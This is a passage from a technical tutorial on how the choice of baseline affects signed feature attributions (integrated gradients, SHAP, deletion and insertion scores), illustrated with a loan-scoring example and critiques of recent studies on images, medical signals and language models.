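Another baseline adds bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise to the photograph itself, centered on each pixel's own value. In a linear model, the average contribution of every feature is then zero, because the baseline is above the feature's value as often as below it. The refused loan applicant would get 0, 0 and 0. In a network, whatever remains after averaging comes from curvature. Sturmfels and colleagues get the sign wrong when they rewrite the formula for this case. They multiply the slope by the noise, but the input minus the baseline is *minus* the noise, so their version reverses every sign. The error is not visible in a picture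 of absolute values.

Expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients, removes the specks by averaging over many baselines. For each sample, it picks a random baseline and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input, multiplies the slope there by the feature's difference from the baseline, and adds the result to the average. The baselines can be noise or a background sample of photographs from the training set. Training photographs keep the natural similarity between neighbouring pixels, which independent noise destroys.

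Averaging over many baselines requires sampling both the baseline and the position on the line. With the same number of samples, the contributions therefore add up less accurately to the difference in the model's output than they do with one baseline. The user also has to choose a set of images, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline. They tested the baselines by removing highly ranked pixels but did not name a best one from the results.

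Choosing the baseline that gives the best-looking picture is unreliable, because a convincing picture can miss what the network uses. In one experiment, a network learned to classify handwritten digits after the top left corner of each image was changed to a shade of grey that gave away the digit. The network was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector missed it and still produced a convincing outline of the digit.

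### Healthy tissue and resting hearts

In medicine, there is often a natural baseline. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains models that detect cancer in scanned tissue slides. A slide is too large to process at once, so the software cuts it into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers with an image network, and combines the lists into one prediction for the slide. The explanation assigns credit to these numbers instead of to pixels.

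For a slide with a tumour, Vu and colleagues draw the baseline's patches at random from 30 slides of the opposite class, those without a tumour. They object to the usual choices for several reasons:

- A list of zeros may correspond to no real tissue, or may have an unintended meaning to the model.
- The average of the data set leans towards whichever class is most common.
- Random patches may come from the same class as the slide, in which case there is little difference left to explain.

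These objections are sensible, but the main experiments don't test them. They use the same baseline for every path method on a given slide, so we can use the scores to compare the methods but not to compare healthy tissue with zeros or averages as a baseline.

The opposite class also needs a definition. It is obvious when the classes are tumour and no tumour, but one of the data sets has three types of kidney cancer. The features that separate clear cell carcinoma from the papillary type may differ from those that separate it from the chromophobe type. A baseline drawn from both of these other types mixes the two comparisons, and the user may want only one.

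The paper's new method also makes the sign harder to interpret. Ordinary integrated gradients divides the change in one output among the features, whereas Vu and colleagues divide the squared distance between the model's raw class scores for the input and for the baseline. A squared distance can't be negative, so a positive contribution means only that a feature moves the outputs away from the baseline's, in any direction.

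In the loan example, with the applicant who just passed as the baseline, the ordinary contributions are −5, −3 and −2, which total −10. The squared distance is 100, and the method divides it into +50, +30 and +20. (In a linear model with one output, each ordinary contribution is multiplied by the total.) The low income now has a large positive number although it lowered the score. This sign change doesn't show in the tissue maps, because Vu and colleagues average absolute values within each patch before drawing them.

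*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) explains a network that recognises physical activity from the heart's electrical signal. It uses a resting recording as the baseline, because no living body produces a signal of all zeros and cardiologists already compare recordings with one taken at rest. Heart recordings need one more step, because the two recordings may start at different moments of the heartbeat. Subtracting one from the other could then compare a peak with a flat stretch and produce differences unrelated to exertion.

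They therefore shift the resting signal by up to one heartbeat, multiply it point by point with the recording at each position, and keep the position where the sum of the products is largest. Their formula uses the absolute value of the sum, which is a little risky because it could select a position where the peaks of one signal line up with the troughs of the other.

### Words and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. One can therefore remove a word by changing its embeddings, its tokens or the text itself.

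The simplest baseline for text sets every embedding to zero. Bastings and Filippova list this as one option for integrated gradients and a row of mask tokens as another. A mask token marks a gap that some models are trained to fill. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for such a model, on the grounds that its training included many examples of words replaced by masks. Autoregressive models, which predict the next token from the previous ones, have no equivalent, because they aren't trained to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information.

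The mask token is the better baseline for models that have one. However, integrated gradients also evaluates points between the mask's embedding and the word's, and these blends don't appear in training.

Padding tokens are fillers that make texts equally long. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) used them instead of zeros in a test that measures the effect of removing tokens. The text kept its length, and the model could still attend to the filled positions. On the LLaMA and Qwen models, the paper's own methods kept their ranking against the competing ones. This is reassuring for someone choosing a method, but it doesn't show that a particular word keeps its contribution, or even its sign, because the experiment changed the replacement in the test and not the baseline of the explanations.

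The experiment tried to avoid start and end tokens because they can attract a model's attention whatever the text is about. It didn't quite succeed on Qwen, where the padding token is also the end token. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning, uses the end token as its baseline. It replaces the embeddings of chosen prompt tokens with that of the end token, and divides the resulting change in the log probability of a fixed response among the chosen tokens. If the end token does attract attention, the contributions partly describe the effect of inserting it, as well as the effect of removing the original token.

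Deleting a word avoids artificial tokens, but it moves the later words forward and can change what they mean. For example, deleting "not" turns a review that called a film "not good" into a favourable one. This is a real effect of the deletion, but it differs from the effect of having no information about the word. The remaining text may also be ungrammatical, and Bastings and Filippova warn that a fall in probability may then come from the odd input rather than the loss of an important word.

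Deletion works best for units that a text can do without. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, asked a model to judge a favourable film review and put four worked examples in the prompt. Their baseline was the same prompt without the examples. All four examples contributed negatively to the answer "Positive", including −0.28 for one that was itself a positive review. Broken grammar can't explain these scores, because the prompt is still an ordinary one without the examples.

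The way a model splits its input into tokens can also affect the result. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) discusses a test of DNA models in which researchers replace single letters with N, for "unknown". One model, DNABERT-2, groups frequent letter sequences into longer tokens, and an N breaks these groups up. The paper reports that replacing 20 to 50 letters makes the input 1.28 to 1.67 times as long in tokens. The output therefore responds to the changed tokens as well as to the missing letters. A misspelt or partly masked English word can cause the same problem.

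Replacing a word with a plausible alternative keeps the text natural. Miglani and colleagues describe this for Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods. In their example prompt, Dave lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and works as a lawyer. The user can replace "Dave" with "Sarah", "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "lawyer" with "doctor", or supply a list of names to draw from. City and state should change together to avoid placing Seattle in Florida.

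With this approach, "Palm Coast" contributed +1.08 to golf and −0.88 to hiking. These figures must be changes in log probability, because a probability can't rise by more than 1. An increase of 1.08 makes golf nearly three times as likely. Both figures are relative to the replacements for Palm Coast. Seattle is close to mountains, so using it as a replacement would make Palm Coast appear to count against hiking. A city on a plain might give the opposite sign. The name "Dave" contributed +0.47 to golf and −0.45 to cooking, and a user who suspects a gender stereotype wants to see this comparison with other names.

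Recent work has no common default baseline for text. *DeltaTrace* uses the end token and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the mask token. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a model's uncertainty, averages over whole reference prompts, using 256 for SmolLM3 and three sets of 1,024 for a Llama model. Subtracting one prompt from another compares each word with whatever is at the same position in the other prompt. In Captum, a user can set the replacements for a template like the one about Dave. But the integrated gradients example that Miglani and colleagues print does not specify a baseline, so anyone who copies it gets the software's default. It is worth looking up that default and setting the baseline explicitly before interpreting the signs of the attributions.

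### Activations inside the model

A network's units pass numbers called activations to one another. To find out how a unit affects a particular output, researchers commonly replace its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input.

Suppose the lender's formula runs as a small network. One unit computes strength = 50 × income + 30 × history, and the score is 20 + strength − 20 × debt. For the refused applicant, the strength is 45 and the score is 55.

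| Replacement | Strength | New score | Unit's contribution | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | +45 | what the score would lose without the unit's output |
| Average over applicants | 40 | 50 | +5 | how far this applicant's strength is from the usual |
| Value for the applicant who just passed | 53 | 63 | −8 | how much of the gap to that applicant passes through the unit |

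The unit helps the applicant, helps slightly or hurts, depending on the replacement, and the three numbers answer different questions.

What zero means for a unit can depend on an arbitrary offset, even though setting the unit to zero looks like the cleanest way to switch it off. If the unit output strength − 40 instead, and the constant in the score were raised from 20 to 60, every applicant would get the same score as before. But setting the unit to zero would now remove only 5 points, because zero would be the average. Ordinary training does not force a network into one version or the other. Zero is easiest to defend where it is the usual value, as with the features that Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off in GPT-2, only a few of which are active at a time.

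Using a unit's average activation as the baseline removes what is particular to this input and keeps what the unit always supplies, which is often what a researcher wants. But the unit may never have that average value. Suppose one unit outputs 0 on half of all prompts and 10 on the other half, and a second unit receives that output and returns 1 if it is more than 7 and 0 otherwise. On a prompt where the first unit outputs 10, replacing that value with the average of 5 lowers the final output by 1, as does replacing it with 0. Replacing it with the unit's value on a randomly chosen prompt lowers the final output by 1 half of the time, or by 0.5 on average.

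A baseline value taken from another prompt is always one that the unit can have. The combination of values may still be new to the network, because the surrounding units keep their values from the original prompt. The choice of prompt also determines which units can have a nonzero contribution. If one prompt places Dave in Palm Coast and the other in Seattle, a unit that registers only the presence of some city may have the same activation in both. Its contribution is then zero, like that of a black pixel against a black baseline, even if the model couldn't complete the sentence without it. The other prompt is therefore a suitable baseline for finding the units that distinguish the two cities, but not for finding the units that the sentence needs.

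### Changing the path

Another line of work keeps the baseline and changes the route from it to the input, in the hope of making the result less noisy and less dependent on the starting point. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, object to the straight line because it brings in the outlines of an image and its finest grain at the same rate. Networks react erratically to fine grain, and the erratic slopes end up in the explanation. Their method brings in the broad structure first:

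1. Subtract the baseline from the image. For each colour channel, this gives a table of differences, Δ.
2. Write Δ as a sum of simple patterns, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers, and it has a strength σ. The patterns are sorted from the strongest, σ₁, to the weakest.
3. Give each pattern a time window on the way from 0 to 1. Pattern i starts at (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁) and is complete ω later. The setting ω controls how much the windows overlap. Kim and colleagues use 0.4, and with a value of 1 all patterns grow together, which is the straight line again.
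4. Move from the baseline to the image in 200 steps, adding the patterns on this schedule.
5. At each step, multiply every pixel's slope by the change in that pixel, and add up the products.

With ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern is complete 40% of the way along the path. A pattern a quarter as strong starts at 45% and is complete at 85%. The contributions still add up to the difference between the two outputs, and computing time increases by about 16%.

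The main experiments use a black image as the baseline, as does most work with integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues list the fixed baseline among the method's limitations. They also report that their benchmark scores changed less than those of integrated gradients when they replaced black with an average colour or a blurred copy. However, individual contributions can change even when the benchmark score is stable.

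The spectral path can also give black pixels a nonzero attribution, even against a black baseline. Consider an image of four pixels, with white in three corners and black in the bottom right. The strongest pattern on its own is a smooth approximation of this image, in which the bottom right pixel has a brightness of 0.45. Along the path, that pixel first brightens, then fades back to black as the weaker pattern is added. If the model multiplies the top left pixel by the bottom right one, its output is 0 for both the image and the baseline. The straight line gives both pixels an attribution of 0, while the spectral path gives about +0.22 to the top left and −0.22 to the bottom right.

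A pixel that has the baseline's colour can therefore get credit, but this credit comes from the path's detour and doesn't usefully correct the method's blindness to such pixels. A user would see a negative contribution from a pixel that is the same in both images, even though the output is also the same. The guarantee about signs from the section on computing contributions doesn't apply here, because it covers only paths that never turn back.

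*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) goes further and specifies the reference by the output it should produce. The method starts at the image and changes it step by step until the model's prediction is as close as it can get to equal probabilities for all classes. This is the neutral-output idea again, but the user can choose a different target output, such as a tie between two classes, which would be the counterpart of the lender's pass mark.

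The contributions are still measured relative to a baseline, which is the image at which the method stops. This image is different for every input, and the model's prediction for it can be some way from neutral. For ResNet-50, the distance from neutral averaged 2.4 on a standard measure that runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 6.9 for complete certainty among 1,000 classes, even without the method's usual limit on step size. The method also took 4.7 to 22.3 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps. Users should save the final image and the model's prediction for it, since the signs are relative to that image and not to an ideal state of no information.

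## Testing whether the explanation depends on the baseline

A chart of signed contributions shows the result for one baseline or one background sample. The bars alone don't show whether another reasonable choice would have turned some of them around, so the user has to run the explanation again and compare. A sign can also change because of a rough approximation or an unlucky random sample, and the steps below check for those causes first:

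1. Write down which output the chart explains, and the model's value for it at the input and at the baseline.
2. Add up the contributions and compare the total with the difference between those two values.
3. Run the explanation several times with the same baseline and different random seeds, and record how much each contribution varies. If the baseline is a background sample, draw a fresh sample from the same people each time.
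4. Repeat it with other defensible baselines, chosen before looking at any results.
5. For each feature, count how often each sign occurs. Then measure how far the ranking of the features moves.

Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar order for investigating why two methods disagree. They check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare the baselines, then estimate each method's approximation error. They count the disagreement as real only if all of these match.

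### Ruling out other causes

Suppose the lender explains the refused applicant's score using the applicant who just passed as the baseline. Step 1 gives a score of 55 for the refused applicant and 65 for the baseline. The lender should use the score throughout, because switching to a probability or to the yes-or-no decision changes the bars even when the baseline stays the same.

In step 2, the contributions −5, −3 and −2 add up to the difference of −10. If the contributions from integrated gradients don't add up to the difference, doubling the number of points along the line should shrink the gap. Contributions from occlusion and gradient × input need not add up to the difference, so their gap doesn't measure the quality of the calculation.

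A correct total doesn't prove that the individual contributions are right. Software that estimates Shapley values by sampling feature orders at random gets the right total even from a single order. For x₁·x₂² at (1, 1), a single order assigns 0 to one feature and 1 to the other, but the correct value for each is 1/2.

Step 3 catches this kind of error. It also shows how much a contribution depends on which people happened to be in the background sample. Suppose each loan feature has a standard deviation of 0.2 among applicants, and the software draws 40 of them at random. The standard error of a contribution is then the size of the weight × 0.2/√40:

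| | Against all applicants | Standard error with 40 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +5 | 1.6 |
| History | 0 | 0.9 |
| Debt | −2 | 0.6 |

The signs for income and debt are fairly reliable, since both contributions are about three standard errors from zero. The contribution of history will be positive in about half of the runs and negative in the rest, but a user who runs the software once will see a small bar with a definite direction. Halving the standard error takes four times as many applicants. Integrated gradients with a single fixed baseline involves no random choices, so repeating it is useful only with more points along the path; otherwise it produces the same numbers.

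### Signs and ranks for the refused applicant

The lender can now change the baseline. The table gives the contributions against the three baselines from the section on tabular data (all zeros, the average applicant and the applicant who just passed). It also gives them against three applicants who all score exactly 65, at (0.7, 0.6, 0.4), (0.9, 0.3, 0.45) and about (0.73, 0.58, 0.45).

| | Zeros, average, just passed | Signs | Three applicants with 65 points | Signs |
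|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +30, +5, −5 | positive in 2 of 3 | −5, −15, −6.58 | negative in 3 of 3 |
| History | +15, 0, −3 | one positive, one zero, one negative | −3, +6, −2.37 | negative in 2 of 3 |
| Debt | −10, −2, −2 | negative in 3 of 3 | −2, −1, −1.05 | negative in 3 of 3 |

Only debt keeps its sign under the first three baselines, all of which have less debt than the applicant's 0.5. A baseline with a debt of 0.6 would give debt an attribution of +2, so its sign isn't a fixed property of the applicant.

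With a background sample, the user can treat each row as a separate baseline and count how often a feature's attribution is positive or negative. In a linear model, if income's attribution is positive against 70% of the rows, the applicant earns more than 70% of the people in the sample.

A ranking by size can hide a change of sign. Rankings are often compared using Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, and runs from 1 for the same ranking to −1 for the reverse. Ranked by size, the features are in the same order (income, history, debt) against both the all-zero baseline and the applicant who just passed, so tau is 1. Yet income and history each change sign between the two baselines. Ranked by signed value, from the most positive to the most negative, the order reverses and tau is −1. Stable rankings of absolute values therefore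 don't show that the signs are stable.

When a model has hundreds of features and most are unimportant, users often compare only the top few from each explanation. They can use the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that appear in both top lists divided by the number that appear in either.

### A changed sign may answer a changed question

The attribution for income changes sign in the first group because each of the three baselines sets a different comparison. Sarpong and Commey consider it correct for an explanation to depend on the baseline unless researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one correct attribution.

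This is right for the first group but a little too lenient for the second. All three baselines in the second group are used to answer the same question, why the applicant got 55 points instead of the 65 needed, but history is negative against two of them and positive against the other. The lender could state its baseline, claim nothing special for it, and still give the applicant an answer that would reverse if another borderline applicant were the baseline. It is safer to tell the applicant that low income and high debt account for part of the gap against all three, and that whether history helped or hurt depends on which borderline applicant is used for comparison.

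Sign counts are therefore most useful within a group of baselines chosen to answer the same question. Pooling both groups would make income negative in four of six comparisons, or three of five if we count the applicant at (0.7, 0.6, 0.4), who appears twice, only once. Both figures mean little because the two groups answer different questions.

### Studies with a known answer

These counts cannot show whether a method has calculated the contributions correctly for a complicated model. To test that, researchers train a network on a task built from a known formula and compare the explanations with what the formula implies.

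Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a small network on 2,000 examples of

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

and explained its predictions for 1,000 others. X₁ and X₂ follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2. X₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 in 40% of cases and otherwise 0. The slopes came out close to 1 for X₁, X₂ and X₄ in every case, whatever the features' values. Integrated gradients did reflect the features' values, and its results shifted when the researchers replaced a baseline of zeros with the average of each feature.

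The formula shows how large this shift should be. When X₂ = 1.5, its contribution is +1.5 against a baseline of zero and −0.5 against the average of 2. The sign differs whenever X₂ lies between 0 and 2, which happens in about 48% of cases. The contribution of X₃ is X₃² against zero and X₃² − 0.25 against the average, so it goes from positive to negative in a third of cases. The contribution of X₁ doesn't change, because its average is zero.

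Koenen and Wright also write that gradient × input gives precisely the expected distribution of effects for a zero baseline. For X₃, this can be true only of the shape of the distribution, because gradient × input doubles the contribution of a squared term.

They argue that much of the reported disagreement between methods comes from such differences in what the methods measure. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, they took one feature at a time and compared its contributions across people. These contributions correlated strongly between methods that use more than the slope alone, although the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most for a given person. Changing the baseline can produce this pattern. In a linear model, it shifts a feature's contribution by the same amount for everyone, so the correlation across people stays at exactly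 1, but it can change which features appear most important for each person. A test of the baseline should therefore compare the features within one explanation.

Mamalakis and colleagues built a benchmark that tests the signs of attributions in images. Each image has 65 × 65 pixels and contains outlines of circles and squares, and a network has to decide which shape covers more pixels. They trained the network on 450,000 images, and it classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 new ones correctly. For the answer "circles", every pixel on a circle should have a positive contribution and every pixel on a square a negative one.

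Mamalakis and colleagues point out that even this answer holds only relative to a blank baseline image. If the baseline had every pixel switched on, integrated gradients would assign exactly zero to all the circles and squares and the whole difference in output to the empty pixels. A method may therefore fail the benchmark only because it used a different baseline.

The paper warns of methods that cannot separate positive from negative contributions, and of methods that ignore inputs equal to zero. The first is a defect for anyone who wants signs. When Koenen and Wright set one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, an older relative of DeepLIFT, to pass on only positive amounts, every negative contribution became zero. Ignoring zeros, however, is correct if zero is the baseline the user wants. In the second task of Mamalakis and colleagues, a network counts atmospheric rivers (long,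 narrow bands of water vapour) on maps of wind and moisture, which they had rescaled so that zero means average conditions. A method that ignores zeros there compares each place with the average, which a meteorologist may well want.

That second task also shows how much the artificial one differs from practice. The climate data covered only 456 days, the network was right 62% of the time, and there was no known answer to check the explanations against. Mamalakis and colleagues deliberately made the artificial data set unrealistically large, because a poorly trained network doesn't follow the formula, and an accurate explanation of it would look wrong when checked against that formula.

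*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* addresses this difficulty using a network that predicts the state of the Lorenz-63 weather model a quarter of a time unit ahead. The data came from a 200,000-step run, and the network explained 99.99% of the variance in the held-out test data. The researchers explained its forecasts at 4,000 points from a separate run. They then used the Lorenz model's three equations, without the network, to calculate what the slopes and contributions should be. They made separate calculations for slopes, for methods with a built-in baseline, and for methods where the user chooses one, so that each method had a reference of the same kind.

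The main finding is that these groups of methods measure different things, and their results differ most in sign. The network's explanations could also be furthest from the physics where its forecasts were best. This can happen because a network can forecast almost perfectly even when its slopes are badly wrong. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. A correct explanation would show the network's wrong slopes, so a mismatch with the equations can come from the network, the method or both.

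Lorenz-63 also has only three inputs. The paper says the system can't address how much computing the methods need, large numbers of strongly correlated inputs, or cases where experts have to judge an explanation without equations to consult. Correlation matters for the loan too, but the features in Koenen and Wright's formula vary independently, so it can't show what happens when people with high incomes also tend to have large debts.

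### Measured effects on real data

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers usually test whether the features an explanation ranks highest matter to the model. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, did this on five tabular data sets with 11 to 561 features, covering physical activity, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and COMPAS. They explained small neural networks with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a version of SHAP for networks, and another type of classifier with Kernel SHAP. For each baseline, they replaced a growing share of the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the model's predictions got worse.

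No baseline was best in every test. A constant, a background sample, a blurred copy of the row and Gaussian noise around the row's own values all did reasonably well. Values drawn evenly from each feature's range and the most distant row often did little or no better than a random baseline. Haug and colleagues suggest that these two baselines produce values unlike the real data. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well.

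The constant may have done well because the researchers had standardised the numerical columns, so a constant of zero would have represented the average row.

The success of Gaussian noise points to a weakness in the test. With noise centred on a person's own values, the sign of each contribution in a linear model is random. Contributions still tend to have a larger magnitude for features with larger weights, which may be enough to do well on a test that checks only which features rank first. The study is good evidence that the baseline affects which features an explanation identifies, but it provides little evidence about whether their signs are correct.

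A newer study found that explanations changed much less with the baseline. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained a network to recognise depression from electrical recordings of the brain, made with 19 electrodes on 70 patients and 70 healthy people. The network classified 91% of people correctly on average. When the researchers changed the baseline for integrated gradients, Kendall's tau between the electrode rankings stayed high, and the lists of the top one, three and five electrodes changed little, so they call the main patterns reasonably stable.

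This result is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know which electrodes the network relies on overall. But Šarčević and Frid averaged absolute values over time, recordings and people before ranking the electrodes, so the result doesn't cover signs or individual patients. In the loan example, too, the ranking by size stayed the same under both baselines, even though two of the three signs differed. It is also unclear which baselines Šarčević and Frid compared, since they describe zeros and Gaussian noise in their methods section but zeros and a baseline specific to each person in their results section.

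The baseline may also affect a second comparison in the same study, between rankings from different attribution methods. The ranking from integrated gradients agreed closely with that from Grad-CAM, which traces a prediction to activity in the network's later layers (tau = 0.93). The rankings from DeepSHAP, the version of SHAP for neural networks, agreed much less with those from the other methods (tau = 0.36 to 0.44). Šarčević and Frid attribute this to the different assumptions behind the methods. But DeepSHAP also used a different baseline, a background sample of 40 recordings from the training data. Running integrated gradients against the same 40 recordings would separate the effect of the method from that of the baseline.

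### Deletion and insertion scores

For images, the usual tests work like Haug and colleagues' test. To compute a deletion score, the software starts with the whole image and replaces its pixels step by step, beginning with the one the explanation ranks highest. After each step, it records the model's output for the class in question. If the explanation ranks the right pixels highest, the output falls quickly, so a low average is good. To compute an insertion score, the software starts with an image that contains only replacement values and restores the real pixels in the same order, so a high average is good.

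Both scores need a value to put in place of the missing pixels, which is a baseline under another name. The loan formula shows what this does. One explanation compares the refused applicant with the all-zero baseline and ranks the features as income, history, debt. The other uses the applicant who just passed, and its ranking by signed value is debt, history, income. These are the deletion scores, averaged over the four stages from the original applicant to the complete replacement:

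| Replacement values | Ranking from the all-zero baseline | Ranking from the applicant who just passed | Better (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 27.5 (55, 25, 10, 20) | 47.5 (55, 65, 50, 20) | all-zero baseline |
| Applicant who just passed | 60.75 (55, 60, 63, 65) | 59.25 (55, 57, 60, 65) | applicant who just passed |

Each explanation scores higher than the other when the test uses that explanation's baseline. This always happens in a linear model, because a feature's contribution is exactly the drop in output when the test replaces the feature with the same baseline value. Both explanations are correct, so the score measures only whether the explanation and the test use the same baseline.

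*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for linear models. If the test replaces features with zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (which averages over random masks) get the best deletion scores. If the test adds random noise instead, the plain slope and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, score best. With added noise, the change in output depends on a feature's weight and not on its current value, which favours methods that report weights.

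The same thing happens in large networks. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels with noise, a single colour, local averages, shuffled pixels, or versions that kept part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed considerably with the replacement. Anyone could therefore make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it.

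Insertion scores ranked methods more consistently than deletion scores across 11 kinds of replacement values, but Picard and colleagues don't consider this an advantage, because an insertion test begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, unlike anything in the training data. They found that 80% of the insertion score came from such unrealistic images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to real ones. A method can get a high insertion score by quickly making the unrealistic image look normal. The network also often assigned a definite class to images made only of replacement values, so these images were not neutral.

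They conclude that a good replacement should remove information without making the image strange, and that none of the existing replacements they tested did both. They propose searching for an image that produces zeros in the network's second-to-last layer. They report that this is a better compromise between the two aims, although the replacement has to be computed separately for every network.

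The baseline inside the explanation also changes the score. Kim and colleagues measured this on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. Their score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. They compared integrated gradients with their own spectral method and with guided integrated gradients, which changes the pixels with the smallest slopes first:

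| Baseline of the explanation | Integrated gradients | Guided integrated gradients | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero image | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean image | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred image | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero image with a blurred one nearly doubles the score of integrated gradients. The three methods rank differently in every row, and with the mean image the guided method scores higher than the spectral one. The spectral method has the highest average and varies least, but a user who already has integrated gradients could get most of the improvement by changing the baseline.

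This also changes how to read their main comparison, in which integrated gradients with a zero image came eighth of ten methods on the same network, with a score of 0.159. A score of 0.304 would have put it third. The second-place method, which scored 0.312, starts from a blurred image, so much of its lead over integrated gradients may come from the starting image rather than its path. Some of the gain from blurring may also come from the test. If the test fills in missing pixels with a blurred copy too, explanations with a blurred baseline have the same advantage as the matching explanations in the loan example.

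Retraining the model after replacing the highest-ranked pixels in all the training images can reduce the problem. The new model can learn to ignore the replacement values, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to come from lost information. Kim and colleagues did this on small colour photographs, and their method again performed best. Sarpong and Commey consider retraining one of the more defensible tests, but it takes a lot of computation. It also measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data, whereas a refused applicant wants to know how the existing model reached its score.

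### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes attributions. This is how a lender might fill it in for the refused applicant:

| Item | Entry for the loan |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, its training and the output explained | the scoring formula; the score in points, not the decision |
| 2. Features, grouping and display | income, history and debt; signed, in points |
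| 3. Baseline or background sample | an applicant at (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) |
| 4. What happens to an absent feature | it takes the baseline's value |
| 5. Path, or way of choosing orders | not needed, because every order gives the same result |
| 6. Axioms that hold and don't hold | completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry hold |
| 7. Approximation and random seeds | exact calculation, nothing random |
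| 8. Sanity check | changing the weights changes the contributions |
| 9. Measures of faithfulness and stability | replacing each feature changes the score by its contribution; a change of 0.01 in income moves its contribution by 0.5 points |
| 10. Known problems | features may be correlated; history's sign depends on the baseline |

Item 8 refers to a test for neural networks. Researchers give the network random weights or retrain it on shuffled answers. If the explanation barely changes, it can't be describing what the network has learned.

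The checklist requires authors to state their baseline, but not to try a second one. The stability measures it suggests cover small changes to the input and variation between samples. A chart can therefore meet all ten requirements even if most of its signs would change with an equally sensible baseline. The missing information takes little space: the baseline's output, the other baselines the user tried, how many of them gave each sign, and how far the ranking moved. If the baseline is a background sample, the authors should also say who chose the rows and by what rule, because a selectively chosen sample can hide a feature's role in the model.

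Two sentences are enough to explain the result to the refused applicant: "Compared with an applicant who just passed with 65 points, you lost 5 points on income, 3 on credit history and 2 on debt. We repeated the comparison with two other applicants who had 65 points and found that income and debt counted against you both times, and credit history once."

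## Reading the sign, the size and the zero

The explanation for the refused applicant included a baseline, its score and a unit. A bar labelled "income −5" has no baseline and no unit, so a reader has to guess them. Against the average applicant, who scores 52 points, the three contributions are +5, 0 and −2, and they support these sentences:

| Contribution | Correct reading | Does not follow |
|---|---|---|
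| Income +5 | "Compared with the average applicant, who scores 52 points, your income of 0.6 instead of 0.5 accounts for 5 more points." | Your income was high enough for the loan. |
| Debt −2 | "Compared with the average applicant, who scores 52 points, your debt of 0.5 instead of 0.4 accounts for 2 fewer points." | The lender refused you because of your debt. |
| History 0 | "Your credit history is the same as that of the average applicant, who scores 52 points, so it accounts for none of the 3-point difference." | Your credit history doesn't affect your score. |

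"Accounts for" is cautious wording. With this formula, the lender could also say the score would drop by 5 points if income went back to 0.5. In a model whose features interact, that stronger claim may be false. If the baseline is a background sample, the sentence should begin with something like "On average, compared with 100 past applicants".

The reader also needs to know which output the bars explain. If the lender's model predicted the risk of default instead of a score, income would get a negative bar and debt a positive one for the same applicant and baseline. Colour can also confuse readers, because SHAP's charts show the features that raise a credit score in red. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that the charts use red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones, the reverse of common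 colour scales.

### The sign is not a direction of change

In the earlier example, a customer uses 75% of a credit-card limit and the score is f(x) = 4x(1 − x). Against an unused card, card use contributes +0.75. But the slope, 4 − 8x, is −2 at x = 0.75, so going from 75% to 76% lowers the score to about 0.73, while going down to 50% raises it to 1. A reader might wrongly conclude from the +0.75 that using more of the limit would help.

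The contribution covers the whole range from x = 0 to x = 0.75, over which the score rises to 1 and then falls. Dividing the contribution by the change in x gives an average slope of +1 over that range, but the slope at the customer's current position is negative.

If the output only rises or only falls as a feature increases, whatever the other features' values, a reader can work out the direction from the contribution, the feature's value and its baseline value. The refused applicant has more debt than the average applicant, and debt's contribution is −2, so more debt must lower the score. A chart should therefore show the feature's value and its baseline value beside each bar. Those values aren't enough for the card score, so the user needs a curve of the score against card use, with the customer's position marked.

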